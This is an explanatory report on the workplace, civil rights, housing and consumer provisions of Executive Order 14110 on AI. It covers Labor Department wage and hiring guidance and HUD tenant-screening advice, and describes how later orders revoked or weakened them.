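# Civil rights, labor and consumer provisions in Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI

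## What did the order say about discrimination, work, consumers and privacy, and what force did it have?

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was a set of instructions to US government agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). He signed it on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order contained more than 100 directives, according to the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). They ranged from testing whether AI models could help someone build a weapon to hiring data scientists.

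Sections 6 to 9 of the order concerned people affected by AI systems. Section 6 covered workers; section 7, civil rights in policing, public benefits, hiring and housing; section 8, consumers, patients, passengers and students; and section 9, privacy. In the order's opening principles, Biden said that carelessly deployed systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities".

### The force of an executive order

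An executive order instructs federal agencies on how to use the powers Congress has given them. Making new law for private firms takes an act of Congress or an agency regulation issued under a power Congress has delegated. So employers, landlords and lenders acquired no new duties when Biden signed the order. They already had duties under statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act, and Biden's position was that using AI did not excuse them from those duties.

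Under Section 13, agencies had to work within existing law and budgets, and the order created no right that anyone could enforce in court. A tenant rejected by a screening algorithm, for example, could not sue over the housing department's delay in issuing guidance.

Much of what Biden asked for was guidance, meaning an agency's published interpretation of existing law or its advice on good practice. Unlike a regulation, guidance creates no new legal duty. Firms still take it into account because it shows how the enforcer is likely to interpret the law, but a later administration can withdraw it far more easily than it can repeal a regulation.

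The main duties in sections 6 to 9 were as follows, with deadlines counted from 30 October 2023 unless noted.

| Section | Duty | Agency | Deadline | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6(a) | Reports on AI's labor-market effects and on support for displaced workers | Council of Economic Advisers; Labor | 180 days | shall |
| 6(b)(i) | Principles and best practices for employers | Labor | 180 days | shall |
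| 6(b)(ii) | Encourage use of those principles in agency programs | All agencies | none | shall consider |
| 6(b)(iii) | Guidance on paying AI-monitored workers for all hours worked | Labor | none | shall |
| 7.1(a) | Meeting of federal civil rights offices | Justice | 90 days | shall |
| 7.1(b) | Report on AI in criminal justice | Justice | 365 days | shall |
| 7.2(b) | Plan (Health) and guidance (Agriculture) on automated systems in public benefits | Health and Human Services; Agriculture | 180 days | shall |
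| 7.3(a) | Guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring | Labor | 365 days | shall |
| 7.3(b) | Have regulated firms check lending and appraisal models for bias | Federal Housing Finance Agency; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | none | are encouraged to consider |
| 7.3(c) | Guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements | Housing and Urban Development; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 180 days | shall (Housing); is encouraged to (Bureau) |
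| 8(a) | Protect consumers from AI-related fraud, discrimination and privacy threats | Independent regulatory agencies | none | are encouraged to consider |
| 8(b)(i) | AI task force, then a strategic plan | Health and Human Services | 90 days; plan 365 days after that | shall |
| 8(b)(iii) | Help care providers comply with nondiscrimination law | Health and Human Services | 180 days | shall consider |
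| 8(b)(iv) | Safety program to track clinical errors from AI | Health and Human Services | 365 days | shall |
| 8(c) | Set advisory bodies to work on AI in transport | Transportation | 30 to 180 days | shall |
| 8(d) | Resources and an "AI toolkit" for schools | Education | 365 days | shall |
| 8(e) | Act on AI-driven robocalls and robotexts | Federal Communications Commission | none | is encouraged to consider |
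| 9(a) | Review personal data that agencies buy; seek comment on privacy assessments | Office of Management and Budget | none; 180 days | shall |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy | Commerce | 365 days | shall |
| 9(c) | Fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies | National Science Foundation | 120 days | shall |

In the privacy rows, a privacy-enhancing technology is a technical method of using data while limiting what it reveals about individuals. Differential privacy, one such method, puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an analysis reveals.

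The order's verbs determine how much it requires of an agency. "Shall" requires action. "Shall consider" requires only consideration, so an agency head who considers a step and decides against it has complied. "Is encouraged to" imposes no obligation, and it appears mostly where the order addresses independent regulatory agencies. Congress gave these agencies some independence from the White House, and section 3(a) excludes them from the order's definition of "agency". They include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, and the Federal Communications Commission.

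Those three bodies do much of the consumer protection in the United States, so section 8(a), the broadest consumer provision, is also one of the weakest. The firm commands in section 8 went to cabinet departments. Under a single sentence in section 7.3(c), the housing department "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do the same.

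### The contrast with section 4.2

Biden could impose requirements on private companies where a statute already gave him that power. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that allows the president to make demands on industry for national defense. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

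The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

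Sections 6 to 9 contain no comparable reporting requirement. A company that sold résumé-screening software to thousands of employers did not have to report anything under them, regardless of how many applicants the software rejected. This is probably partly because the administration could use a national-security statute for the most powerful models, but Congress had passed no equivalent for hiring tools.

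### What counted as discrimination

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule or tool that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent. Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, a law-firm briefing, gives the example of a job that requires a high school diploma. An employer who demands the diploma only from Black applicants commits disparate treatment, while one who demands it from everyone may be liable for disparate impact if people in some protected group are less likely to have one.

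A disparate impact claim can fail because the employer has a defense. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News Service story, describes how these cases have traditionally worked under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The worker must show a significant statistical disparity and tie it to a specific policy. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker then wins only by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

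Disparate impact suits complaints about software better than intentional discrimination does, because software has no intentions and its makers seldom set out to exclude anyone. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still sort people by ZIP code, which the Justice Department gave as an example of a foreseeable proxy for race.

The order did not define "algorithmic discrimination", although Section 3 defines 33 other terms. The idea came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of recommended principles that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The principles included protection against algorithmic discrimination, safe and effective systems, privacy, notice and explanation, and human oversight.

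In February 2023, Biden's *Executive Order 14091* (2023) on racial equity defined algorithmic discrimination as cases in which automated systems contribute to "unjustified different treatment or impacts" on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. The definition covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and "unjustified" seems to leave room for an employer's defense that the difference is justified. The order also told agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity", and to consider consulting their civil rights offices about it.

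Strictly, the definition of algorithmic discrimination applied only to Executive Order 14091. Biden cited that order several times in Executive Order 14110 but did not adopt its definitions, and section 10.1 of the later order lists "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination" as if they were separate things. This imprecision did little legal harm, since agencies could act only against conduct that existing statutes made unlawful. But it left unclear how far beyond those statutes Biden wanted agencies to look when they managed their own AI systems.

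### The Justice Department's part

Section 7.1 put the Attorney General in charge of coordinating civil rights work on AI. Civil rights offices held their first meeting in January 2024, before the deadline, which Madison Alder of the news site FedScoop placed at the end of that month. According to the Justice Department, the participants compared their enforcement plans, reported on their tasks under the order and pledged to keep collaborating. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and officials from the Federal Trade Commission also attended, although Biden could only encourage those agencies to take part.

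After a second meeting, on 3 April 2024, the Justice Department announced that it had launched a public web page on AI and civil rights, and that five more agencies had joined a pledge to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved. By the fourth meeting, in October, its Civil Rights Division had hired a chief technologist, Laura Edelson. The department said that meeting included a discussion of auditing, which means checking whether an algorithm's results are accurate or repeat past bias. This was useful groundwork, but the department's accounts of the first and fourth meetings list only guides, reports and promises, and no lawsuit resulting from the meetings.

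The criminal-justice report was a more substantial product. The department sent Biden a short version on 29 October 2024, exactly 365 days after he signed the order, and published the full 77 pages on 3 December. Some of its recommendations are quite demanding, particularly on risk assessment tools, which estimate such things as whether a defendant will offend again:

- Agencies should not use a tool whose prediction model is a trade secret.
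- An independent evaluator should review the tool, and tests should compare its accuracy across demographic groups.
- Developers should consider using charges or convictions in place of arrests as data, because arrests may reflect disparities in policing.
- The person being scored should, where possible, receive notice and a chance to correct errors.

The Justice Department advised against relying on an AI output alone for decisions as serious as an arrest or the length of a sentence. Its report closes with a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and state and local police forces and courts were free to ignore it. Such advice can still circulate after the order that prompted it is revoked. The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarized the findings for practitioners in April 2025, three months after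 the revocation.

### Revocation and what followed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025), which rescinded dozens of Biden's measures at once. It also revoked Executive Order 14091, which defined algorithmic discrimination, and a 2022 order on policing that had shaped the Justice Department's report.

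Revoking an order does not by itself cancel what agencies have done under it. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed three days after the revocation, required Trump's advisers to review every action taken under the Biden order and identify any that might hinder "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", so the outcome was decided document by document. The Office of Management and Budget also had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

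Revoking the order did not change the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the Fair Labor Standards Act, which only Congress can repeal. An employer whose software unlawfully screened out applicants was just as exposed to a lawsuit as before. But a president does control how hard federal agencies enforce the law, and in April 2025 Trump turned to enforcement.

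Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump told all agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing such liability. The Attorney General and other enforcers had 45 days to review pending cases that relied on it, and agencies had 90 days to review existing court settlements and injunctions. Trump argued that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, which he called unconstitutional.

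The worry about defensive hiring has some merit, since a lawsuit is expensive even for an employer who wins. But Trump also described the doctrine as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with how practitioners describe the law. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that employers are not liable where business necessity justifies the policy. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

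The damage an order like this can do depends on where the protection is written. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programs that receive federal money, but its disparate-impact rules are in agency regulations, which agencies can repeal and have begun to. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported one repeal in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported another in July. Private lawsuits cannot replace agency enforcement, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs have no right to sue under such regulations.

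Disparate-impact liability is more secure in employment law. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that the Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971 and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves.

The administration has been trying to narrow disparate-impact claims. In June 2026, as Knappenberger reported, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In its view, the law reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related. The same presumption would probably apply to AI screening tools. The opinion guides the executive branch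 but does not bind courts. The commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

States can pass their own laws, and Colorado passed one banning "algorithmic discrimination", a term Biden had used. Trump singled out that law in a December 2025 order, saying it might force AI models to give false results (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws.

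## What did it change for workers and job applicants?

The Labor Department did most of the work the order required on employment. In 2024 it published three main documents, covering pay, hiring by federal contractors, and how employers introduce AI into a workplace. All three were guidance, so their force depended on existing law. The pay document was firmly grounded in wage law, while the one on introducing AI had little legal backing and mainly described what the department hoped employers would do.

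### Paid time and monitoring software

On 29 April 2024 Jessica Looman, head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, issued Field Assistance Bulletin 2024-1, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (Looman 2024). She addressed it to the division's regional and district managers, so it showed employers in advance how a wage investigator would read their records.

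The Fair Labor Standards Act requires employers to pay at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, and one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. Time counts as work if the employer requires or permits it, regardless of how much the employee gets done.

Monitoring software tracks keystrokes, mouse clicks, browsing or a face in front of a webcam, and labels the worker "active" or "idle". It would probably label someone reading a printed contract at their desk "idle", even though they are working and the employer owes them wages. Breaks of 20 minutes or less are also generally paid time. Looman therefore told investigators that activity readings do not determine whether an employee was working.

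Longer breaks can be unpaid only if the employer completely relieves the worker of duty. Some timekeeping systems fill in breaks automatically, based on past entries and scheduled shifts. In one of Looman's examples, an employee usually takes a 30-minute unpaid meal break but skips it on a busy day. If the software deducts the half hour anyway and nobody corrects it, the employer has failed to pay for time worked.

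Waiting time is harder to classify. Some hotels use software that sends a cleaner to a room when a guest checks out and reorders the list of rooms throughout the day. A cleaner who finishes one room may have to wait for her next assignment. If she has to stay nearby and has no set time to return, she is legally "engaged to wait", and the employer must pay her. The wait would be unpaid only if the employer told her in advance that she could leave, set a time for her to come back, and gave her enough time to use for herself.

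Location tracking can cause a similar error. A construction worker's phone may clock him in when he reaches the building site, even though his paid day began earlier at headquarters, where his employer had asked him to collect tools.

Looman also explained how to calculate overtime when software changes a worker's pay rate during the week. Suppose an employee works 25 hours at $18 and 20 hours at $22.50, earning $900 for 45 hours.

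- The regular rate is total pay divided by total hours: $900 ÷ 45 = $20.
- The overtime premium is half the regular rate for each hour over 40: $10 × 5 = $50.
- The employer owes $950.

The premium is only half the regular rate because the $900 already includes ordinary pay for all 45 hours. The employer and employee may instead agree in advance to base the premium on the rate for the work done during the overtime hours. If that rate were $22.50 for all five hours, the premium would be $56.25.

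Errors in counting hours affect this calculation. If the software had wrongly marked five of the 45 hours as idle, payroll would show a 40-hour week and no overtime. The worker would lose the $50 premium and the ordinary pay for those five hours.

Workers can also be wrongly denied family or medical leave if a system undercounts their hours, since federally protected leave generally requires 1,250 hours of service in the previous 12 months. Looman warned that a faulty system could repeat such a violation across an entire workforce.

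The bulletin's guidance on lie detection came closest to ruling out a whole type of product. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or applicants. Looman applied that ban to AI tools used to judge honesty from eye movements, voice or facial expressions, except where the law's narrow exemptions apply. Using software to predict which workers will file a wage complaint could also be unlawful retaliation.

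None of this was new law, but it was useful because it made clear that employers couldn't excuse a mistake by blaming the software, and it gave payroll staff concrete cases to check. The main limitation is that someone still has to notice the error, and a worker who never sees the activity log may not know that it cost them an hour's pay.

### Hiring by federal contractors

Federal contractors had more to lose from ignoring guidance, because the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) could audit them without waiting for a complaint. OFCCP published its AI hiring guide on the same day as Looman's bulletin, six months before Biden's deadline.

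OFCCP's *Artificial Intelligence and Equal Employment Opportunity for Federal Contractors* (2024) gives the example of a résumé scanner that rejects anyone with an employment gap. The rule looks neutral, but it can exclude women who took time off to have a child and people who had treatment for a disability. This is disparate impact, and the usual first test for it is the four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a screening program passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, the term federal guidelines use for such a disparity. The program would have to pass 48 of the women to reach 0.8.

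The four-fifths rule is only a screening test. If the program had passed six of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

If a tool had an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnicity, the contractor had to validate it by showing that it measured something the job required. For a résumé scorer, this might mean showing that people with higher scores later performed better at the work. OFCCP also told contractors to explain why they needed the system, routinely run independent checks for bias and explore less discriminatory alternatives.

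K&L Gates' *OFCCP Guidance Expands Federal Scrutiny of Artificial Intelligence Use by Employers* (2024), a briefing by lawyers who advise employers, describes how an audit would proceed. The contractor would first identify any AI it used in important employment decisions. If auditors found a disparity, the contractor could try to explain it by factors such as preferred qualifications. If the disparity remained, auditors would ask for evidence that the tool was valid and would clear the contractor if it was. OFCCP's *The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs Releases New Guidance* shows that the office had recently updated its standard audit letter to clarify that contractors had to document AI used to recruit, screen or hire.

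The guide listed routine monitoring for disparate impact, before and during a tool's use, only as a voluntary "promising practice". Contractors had to validate a tool and check it for bias only once it had an adverse impact. A contractor that did not monitor its tool might therefore not learn of an adverse impact until an auditor found it. K&L Gates contrasted this approach with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools.

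Record-keeping partly made up for that weakness. Contractors had to keep records of their résumé searches, including the search criteria, and be able to give auditors information about a tool's impact and validity. K&L Gates called these requirements new, although the firm's footnote describes them as consistent with an existing rule on internet applicants. The footnote seems more accurate, since guidance could not have created the duty.

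OFCCP held contractors responsible for discriminatory screening even when they used a vendor's software, and advised them to check that their contracts with the vendor gave auditors access to its records. It also noted that the laws it enforced placed no separate obligations on vendors. K&L Gates saw a possible conflict with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law for employers generally. Three weeks before OFCCP's guidance, the EEOC had argued in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a maker of hiring software, that a vendor could be directly liable if it exercised enough control over applicants' access to jobs.

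The two positions are compatible because the agencies were interpreting different laws. A contractor could have to answer to auditors for a tool while its vendor was sued over the same tool under the Civil Rights Act. But a company that read only the contractor guide could have thought that vendors could not be held liable.

K&L Gates also pointed out that OFCCP had issued the guide without a public comment period or feedback from contractors on compliance problems. The complaint is fair, because much of the guide depended on how much access vendors allow to their models, and contractors could have given the office that information early on.

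### Principles for employers

The department's third document was far broader. It published eight principles for developers and employers in May 2024, a few weeks after Biden's deadline, and added detailed best practices on 16 October. The Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being* contains both. Each principle came with several recommended practices, of which these are examples:

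| Principle | A recommended practice |
|---|---|
| Centering worker empowerment | Bargain in good faith with unions over AI and electronic monitoring |
| Ethically developing AI | Publish impact assessments and independent audits of AI products |
| Governance and human oversight | Do not rely solely on AI for significant employment decisions |
| Transparency | Tell workers in advance what a system is for and what data it collects |
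| Protecting labor and employment rights | Test for disparate impact before deployment and publish the results |
| Using AI to enable workers | Use the least invasive monitoring that serves a defined business purpose |
| Supporting workers affected by AI | Retrain displaced workers for other jobs in the organization where feasible |
| Responsible use of worker data | Get workers' specific consent before sharing their data outside the business, unless the law requires it |

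The department's first principle, which it called its "North Star", was that workers and their representatives should have real input into a system, from its design through to its oversight. An employer could, for example, run a pilot, ask the workers involved what went wrong, and fix those problems before a wider launch.

"Significant employment decisions" included hiring, pay, scheduling, discipline and dismissal. Under the best practices, a manager who used an AI recommendation to dismiss someone would be trained to interpret it. If the recommendation was a principal basis for the decision, the worker would get a plain-language explanation of the system's role and the data it used. The worker could also appeal to a human and, where feasible, correct the data.

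These safeguards are sensible, but the department did not specify how much oversight is "meaningful", so a manager could approve 200 recommendations in an afternoon and still claim to have reviewed them all. The right to an explanation and an appeal probably protects workers more, because it lets them expose a careless review.

The Department of Labor advised employers to collect only the data that a legitimate, defined business purpose requires, and not to monitor workers in places such as locker rooms and break rooms. It suggested that employers who profited from AI "consider" sharing the gains through higher pay or shorter hours. The department also defined algorithmic discrimination in almost the same words as Executive Order 14091.

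In a disclaimer, the department called the document "non-binding" and said it "does not require compliance with the principles". An employer could commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices. Where the department wrote that employers "must" do something, it was generally restating an existing duty, such as complying with workplace safety law.

The best practices were close to what unions were already seeking. The department noted that some unions had been winning contracts that entitled workers to advance notice of new technology, and the best practices recommended similar notice for workplaces without a union. For employers, the recommendations meant published audits, appeal procedures and consultation before buying software, which take time and money. But employers did have a say, since the department drew on listening sessions and on comments from employers, developers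 and unions. The complaint about the contractor guide's lack of consultation therefore applies less to the best practices.

When the Department of Labor announced the best practices, it promised to bring its own operations into line with them. Biden left office three months later, so the department had little time to do this or to persuade anyone else to follow them.

### The two labor-market studies

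Section 6(a) of the order required two reports to the president within 180 days but did not require anyone to publish them. The Council of Economic Advisers was to write one on AI's effects on the labor market, and it published an analysis of this question in July 2024. The analysis treated jobs as most vulnerable if they were highly exposed to AI and had relatively low performance requirements. Exposure alone was a poor guide because AI may help a worker in a complex job while replacing one whose tasks are simpler. This kind of analysis can identify where disruption could occur, but it cannot establish how many people will lose their jobs.

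The other report, from the Labor Department, was to assess whether unemployment insurance and federal job-training programs could support workers displaced by AI, and identify ways to strengthen that support, including new legislation. This report was arguably the more important of the two for workers, because guidance on fair hiring does little for someone whose occupation is shrinking. But only Congress could have funded a major new program.

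### What survives

Looman's bulletin has the most durable content because its rules on breaks, waiting time and overtime come from the Fair Labor Standards Act and long-standing regulations. Those rules would bind employers even if the department withdrew the bulletin.

The contractor guide fared much worse. On 21 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965 and which gave OFCCP its authority over race and sex discrimination. Contractors still have to obey the Civil Rights Act like other employers, and Congress has separately protected disabled people and veterans in contractors' workforces. But the federal government no longer routinely audits contractors for race and sex bias. This is a serious loss where contractors use AI hiring tools, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, let alone how it treated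 other applicants.

Also in January 2025, the EEOC took down its web pages on AI and job discrimination. Some of that material was older than the order, including a 2023 explanation of how the four-fifths rule applies to hiring software.

The four-fifths rule is now in danger. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, 2026). After the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, the Office of Personnel Management removed them from its federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related (OPM, 2026). That change took effect on 31 July and has little direct impact on private employers.

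The EEOC's plans matter more to workers and job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission aimed to finalize its withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. As of early December, it does not appear to have issued a final rule. A separate proposal, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records for comparing selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity.

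Employers may not gain much from the withdrawal, since workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The guidelines also gave employers an accepted way to prove that a test was job-related. Without them, a company defending its résumé scorer in court would be less sure what evidence a judge would accept. Courts might keep using the old standards, and the National Law Review advises employers to keep their validation records.

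The larger risk for workers is that disparities will become harder to find. The EEOC also plans to end the annual reports in which employers with at least 100 staff break down their workforce by job category, race and sex. The law firm Seyfarth describes these reports as the government's most comprehensive source of demographic information on US workforces. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under Biden, argues that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions. She is defending her own agency's approach, but her point is strong because Congress has passed no law specifically on AI in hiring.

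The worker well-being principles were never legally binding, so revoking the order did not change their legal force. Accounts from early 2025 differed over whether the Labor Department had deleted the best practices. The department kept its October 2024 announcement online, under a banner warning that releases may "not reflect current policies", and the document still seems to have been on its website in October 2025. Employers and unions can borrow from the document whatever its official status, and if a union negotiates one of the practices into a contract, it becomes binding on the employer.

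Under Trump, the Labor Department has put more emphasis on training workers to use AI. In August 2025 it encouraged states to spend federal job-training money on AI literacy. The Biden-era document recommended both training and limits on how employers could use AI.

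## What did it change for tenants, benefit recipients, consumers and personal data?

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in renting, selling, financing and advertising homes. On 2 May 2024 HUD (2024) released two documents applying the act to AI, one on tenant screening and the other on online advertising. Both are dated 29 April, two days after Biden's deadline.

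### Screening a tenant

Hundreds of companies sell tenant-screening reports, together earning about $1 billion a year. Their software matches an applicant's details against credit files and court databases, then gives the landlord a list of records, a score, or a "pass" or "fail" result. In its tenant-screening document, HUD (2024) explained how each type of record can mislead.

Suppose a Black woman applies for an apartment. She has a credit score of 640 and a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that pays part of her rent. A previous landlord filed to evict her, but she won the case. She shares a name with someone convicted of a felony. The new landlord's software rejects anyone with a credit score of 700 or less, an eviction filing or a felony record.

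The credit check would exclude her first. According to figures HUD cited, more than half of White households have scores above 700, compared with 21% of Black households, so Black households would pass at less than 42% of the White rate (21 ÷ 50). Housing law has no four-fifths rule, but HUD accepted national statistics as evidence of a disparate impact.

The landlord would then have to show that the cutoff serves a legitimate need. This could be hard because credit scores predict whether people will default on loans, and HUD knew of no study showing that they predict a successful tenancy. Many households in financial trouble pay the rent before their other debts, but on-time rent generally doesn't count toward credit scores. The score is even less relevant for this applicant, since the voucher program has already determined that she can afford the rent and would pay more if her income fell.

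An applicant could fail an eviction check over a case she won, because some databases record the filing but not the outcome. HUD cited a large study in which 22% of eviction records were ambiguous about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history. HUD advised landlords to disregard cases the tenant won and cases whose outcome they couldn't establish.

A criminal background check could wrongly attach a conviction to a rental applicant who has the same name as the person convicted. HUD warned that this error is more common for surnames prevalent among Hispanic, Asian or Black people, and advised tenant-screening companies never to match records on a name alone. It also told them not to offer options such as searching for criminal records from an applicant's entire lifetime.

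Removing race from the inputs of tenant-screening software may not prevent discrimination, since other variables can stand in for it. HUD therefore recommended testing a model's outcomes as well as its inputs, and choosing models that people can interpret. A landlord who can't explain why a model rejected an applicant will struggle to justify the rejection in court.

A landlord who outsources screening is still responsible for the decision. If the screening company acts as the landlord's agent, the landlord is also liable for the company's discrimination, even without knowing about it. HUD said the company could also be liable if it played a substantial role, for example by recommending a denial or helping to set the cutoff.

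Less case law supported holding screening companies liable than HUD's confident wording suggests. Two federal trial courts had accepted that these companies could be liable in certain circumstances, but one of them later found that the plaintiff had not proved the company made housing unavailable. The other case, against SafeRent, settled for about $2.3 million in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside expert validated the score.

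HUD's most practical recommendation was that landlords send detailed denial letters. The landlord would state the required score and the applicant's own, list every other reason for the denial, attach the records and explain how to appeal. An applicant could then quickly point out errors, such as an eviction case counted against her that she had won or a conviction that wasn't hers. Without such a letter, she might pay another application fee elsewhere and be rejected again because of the same errors.

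### Advertising without a discriminatory target

Some people never apply because they don't see the listing. In its second document, HUD (2024) described a mortgage lender that selects a whole metropolitan area as the audience for its ad. The advertising platform may still show the ad mainly in wealthier, Whiter neighborhoods.

This happens because platforms usually auction each advertising slot, and the winner depends partly on how likely a person is to click. Suppose the lender will pay $2 per click:

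- In one neighborhood, the platform predicts that 2% of people will click, so showing the ad is worth $2 × 0.02 = 4 cents.
- In another, it predicts 1%, so showing the ad is worth 2 cents.
- A shoe company's ad is worth 3 cents in both places.

The mortgage ad wins every slot in the first neighborhood and none in the second. The prediction might be based on people's incomes, their past responses to loan ads, or whether their friends and relatives have bought homes. These factors can reflect earlier discrimination, even if neither the lender nor the platform intends to discriminate.

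Ad prices can also skew who sees an ad. Research cited by HUD found that advertising to women often costs more than advertising to men, so an advertiser looking for cheap views may reach mostly men. Tools that find people similar to those on an existing list pose another risk. If a real-estate agent uploads the names of people who attended an open house and all of them are White, the platform may find more White people.

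HUD advised platforms to run housing ads through a separate system and to test it by comparing who sees each of two ads for equivalent homes. Advertisers were supposed to monitor results "to the extent possible", but platforms have to do most of this work because advertisers usually can't see the race of the people their ads reached.

### What remains of the housing guidance

HUD withdrew the advertising document with effect from 17 September 2025 but announced this only in April 2026, in its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). HUD's policy is now to keep guidance only if it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. HUD added that the Fair Housing Act still applies and that people can still sue within two years of an alleged violation.

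The tenant-screening document is not among the eight withdrawn in that notice or the 13 more listed by Williams (2026) in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents*. However, HUD has withdrawn much of the guidance that supported it, including its 2016 and 2022 documents on criminal records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also withdrawn its advice against matching records by name alone. The screening document may still formally exist, but landlords have little reason to expect HUD to enforce it.

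In a September 2025 memorandum, HUD gave enforcement priority to cases with clear evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The rejected applicant would probably have no such evidence, since her complaint is about a credit cutoff and inaccurate records.

HUD's regulation on disparate impact is also at risk, because HUD (2026) proposed in January 2026 to delete it. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's (NLIHC) *Memo to Members* explains that HUD would not replace the regulation and would leave the courts to decide how such claims work. In August HUD (2026) proposed removing similar provisions from its rules for recipients of federal housing money and reopened public comment for 60 days. As of early December, HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule.

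Even a final rule would not end disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court allowed them in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* in 2015, and tenants can bring them without HUD's help. But tenants would lose a settled federal test for these claims, and courts might apply different ones.

In August HUD repeated Trump's argument about racial balancing and added that recipients of its funding have to pay for investigations to find disparities. Software audits do cost money and require data on race. But the argument about racial balancing is weaker for tenant screening, because a landlord could judge every applicant by their record of paying rent instead of a credit cutoff.

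It is hard to tell how these changes have affected tenants. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* counts 20,805 complaints handled by private fair housing groups and the Justice Department in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The alliance does not think discrimination fell, because funding cuts forced many groups to reduce their services. HUD also refused to share its complaint data, for the first time since the reports began in 1996.

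States may do some of the enforcement instead. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and other areas (NFHA, 2026).

### Public benefits

The federal government pays for food assistance and much of Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, while states decide who qualifies. Section 7.2 of the order therefore required the health and agriculture departments to advise states on software that the federal government did not run.

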